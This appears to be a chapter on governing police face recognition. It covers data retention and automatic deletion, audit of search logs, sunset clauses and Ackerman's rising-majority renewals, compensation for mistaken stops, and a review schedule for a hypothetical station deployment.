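Retention limits work best when deletion is automatic. After the European Court's *Marper* ruling, Parliament changed the law in 2012, and police removed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles of people without a conviction. Also in 2012, the High Court ruled that London's police had unlawfully kept photographs of people who had been arrested but not convicted. The government responded in 2017 by letting people ask for deletion. In 2018 the Home Office told MPs that officers would have to delete photographs by hand because police computers couldn't link them to the outcome of each case.

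Webster notes that his predecessors were concerned about these photographs and that police are still working out how long to keep them. He wants Parliament to settle this by statute. Police use such photographs to fill watchlists, and a right to ask for deletion does little for people who don't know the police still have their picture. The hypothetical board should therefore have the supplier demonstrate automatic deletion before the city pays anything.

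The police can also delete too much. If they immediately erased all records of a false alert, the lookalike couldn't prove how often officers had stopped him. The police could instead delete the image of his face but keep the time, the similarity score, the officer's decision and the listed person's reference number. Several false alerts for the same listed person would suggest that one lookalike keeps triggering them.

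### Spotting new uses in the logs

Function creep often begins with requests that look small. A good search log records who searched, when, for whom and why, so an auditor can compare the searches with the purpose that justified the system. FBI analysts improperly searched section 702 data for information about state and federal political figures and protesters, according to ABC News.

In 2025 the American news site 404 Media obtained search logs from Flock's number-plate cameras. It found more than 4,000 searches that local police had made for federal officers or with a possible immigration purpose. Some officers had typed "immigration" as the reason. An officer who wanted to hide such a search could type "investigation" instead, so an auditor should also pick searches at random and check the case files.

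At the station, an auditor could watch for scanning after midnight, requests from other agencies and new offences added to the watchlist criteria. Some of these changes may be justified. If the police want to search for a missing child, for example, they can ask the board to approve that use and explain it to passengers.

### Laws that expire

A **sunset clause** makes a law lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. People who want to keep a power then have to win a vote, rather than those who want to end it.

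| Power | What happened when it was due to expire |
|---|---|
| Britain's 1974 terrorism Act | Parliament renewed or replaced it for more than 25 years, then passed a permanent law |
| Fourteen powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 | Congress made them permanent in 2006 |
| Section 215 of the same Act, on business records | Congress renewed it several times, narrowed it in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020 |
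| Section 702, on foreigners' communications | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and it lapsed in 2026 |

In all four cases, lawmakers kept the power the first time it was due to expire. These well-known examples can't show how often legislatures renew such powers in general, but they do show that lawmakers can change a law when they renew it. Congress used the 2015 deadline to end bulk collection of telephone records and the 2024 deadline to make FBI agents give reasons for searches.

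Section 702 also shows that a surveillance power can continue after its law lapses. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that companies must still comply with orders issued before the lapse, and that the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Once those orders run out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

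This transition avoids cutting off useful surveillance overnight but weakens the deadline. Officials may look for another legal basis in the meantime. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators suggested that the administration draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. But the lapse seems to have given critics more influence. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

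### Making each renewal harder

The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of expiry in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After an attack, the government could use emergency powers on its own for about a week, until the legislature could vote. A simple majority could then extend them for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the next two 70 per cent, and every extension after that 80 per cent.

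Ackerman aims to stop emergency powers from becoming normal. A government can often keep its own party's support for years, but it could reach 80 per cent only by persuading much of the opposition that the danger continued.

The votes to renew Section 702 give a rough idea of how strict Ackerman's scheme would be for surveillance powers, although he designed it for short emergencies. In 2012, 72 per cent of those voting in the House of Representatives and 76 per cent in the Senate supported renewal, enough to pass a 60 per cent threshold. In 2018 the figures were 61 and 66 per cent, so a 70 per cent threshold would have ended the programme. Supporters might have saved it by offering a warrant requirement, which many critics wanted.

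However, Ackerman's approach gives a small minority a veto. With an 80 per cent threshold, 21 members out of 100 could end a power that the other 79 thought necessary during a real threat, or demand an unrelated favour for their votes. The approach makes more sense for detention without trial, where the harm to innocent people is severe, than for powers that impose lighter burdens.

A government may also avoid the requirement for rising majorities by using a different law. South Africa's constitution requires a simple majority of the National Assembly for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 per cent for later ones. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government instead used a disaster management law, under which a minister extended the restrictions month by month for about two years. To prevent this, the requirement would have to cover every law that grants similar powers.

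### Complaints and compensation

Some mistakes will happen even under good supervision. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop camera. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000, agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone, and agreed to review earlier cases. His lawsuit thus protected other people too, but the settlement came more than four years after his arrest.

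Most people wouldn't sue over a five-minute stop, so they need an easier way to complain. Webster wants the new regulator to work with the body that handles complaints against British police, and to run an anonymous reporting line for experts and perhaps the public. But a misconduct complaint won't help the lookalike if every officer who stops him is polite and follows the rules.

Prainsack and Buyx (2016), in *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity*, propose a **harm mitigation fund** to remedy harm that is nobody's fault. People independent of the organisation that uses the data would run it. The fund would consider appeals from anyone who claimed that the use of data had harmed them, and could pay them even if nobody had broken a rule. It would publish its criteria for causation and severity, and advise the organisation on how to avoid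 similar harm. People would keep their right to sue. Prainsack and Buyx knew of no such fund in operation in 2016.

They had medical data in mind, but the idea suits the station because people harmed by the use of someone else's data could also apply to the fund. The lookalike is one example, since the police stop him because of another man's photograph. If officers mistakenly stopped people 60 times in six months and the fund paid £100 each time, it would cost £6,000, or £3 for each of the 2,000 regular evening passengers the cameras are meant to protect.

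Prainsack and Buyx would finance the fund from taxation or from a small part of the project's budget. Taxation spreads the cost widely, but charging the police for each mistake would give them a reason to make fewer. It might also give them a reason to dispute claims, so the fund's independent members would have to decide them.

Paying the lookalike doesn't give the police permission to keep stopping him. Prainsack and Buyx consider a use of data to be in the public interest only if no person or group will suffer significant harm, and stopping him five times a month would probably fail that test. They also designed the fund for people who willingly accept a risk to help others, and he never agreed to take one. The fund is better suited to the occasional mistakes that remain after the police have dealt with repeated ones.

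### A review schedule for the station

Suppose a board approves scanning from nine until midnight for six months. It could publish this schedule before the cameras start and ask someone outside the police to carry out the checks.

| When | What the auditor checks | Result that stops the scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first evening | Recognition of volunteers on the watchlist, and deletion of everyone else's faces | The software recognises fewer than 40 per cent of the volunteers' walks, or keeps faces it should delete |
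| Every week | The search log, the watchlist and the threshold | The police have searched for someone outside the approved criteria |
| Every month | Mistaken stops, and repeated false alerts for the same listed person | Officers have stopped the same person by mistake three times |
| After three months | The number of wanted robbers and attackers found | None found, and the police have no convincing explanation |
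| After six months | All the results, compared with what guards would cost | One or none found, or no majority for renewal |

If a deployment failed a weekly or monthly check, the police could resume it after fixing the cause, but a second failure would end it.

The limit at six months needs some arithmetic. Suppose the police expect the cameras to lead them to five wanted robbers or attackers in that time. If such finds occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly *k* finds when *m* are expected is

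*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

With *m* = 5, the chance that the police find one person or none is about 4 per cent, so the board would rarely end a scheme that worked as promised. But a scheme that worked only half as well, with *m* = 2.5, would still pass about seven times in ten. The board therefore shouldn't renew a scheme just because the police have found two people.

The police chief might argue that the cameras found nobody because they frightened the robbers away. If so, evening robberies should have fallen clearly, without a matching rise at the tram stop. Without such a fall, the board has no good evidence of a benefit and should let the approval lapse.

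Ending the scheme also takes some preparation. The contract should let the city leave after each review without a penalty, or the members may keep the cameras to avoid paying it. The police and the supplier would have to delete their copies of the watchlist, and the city would remove the recognition equipment so that the landlord couldn't take it over to count customers. The auditor would keep the record of mistaken stops until the deadline for complaints had passed.
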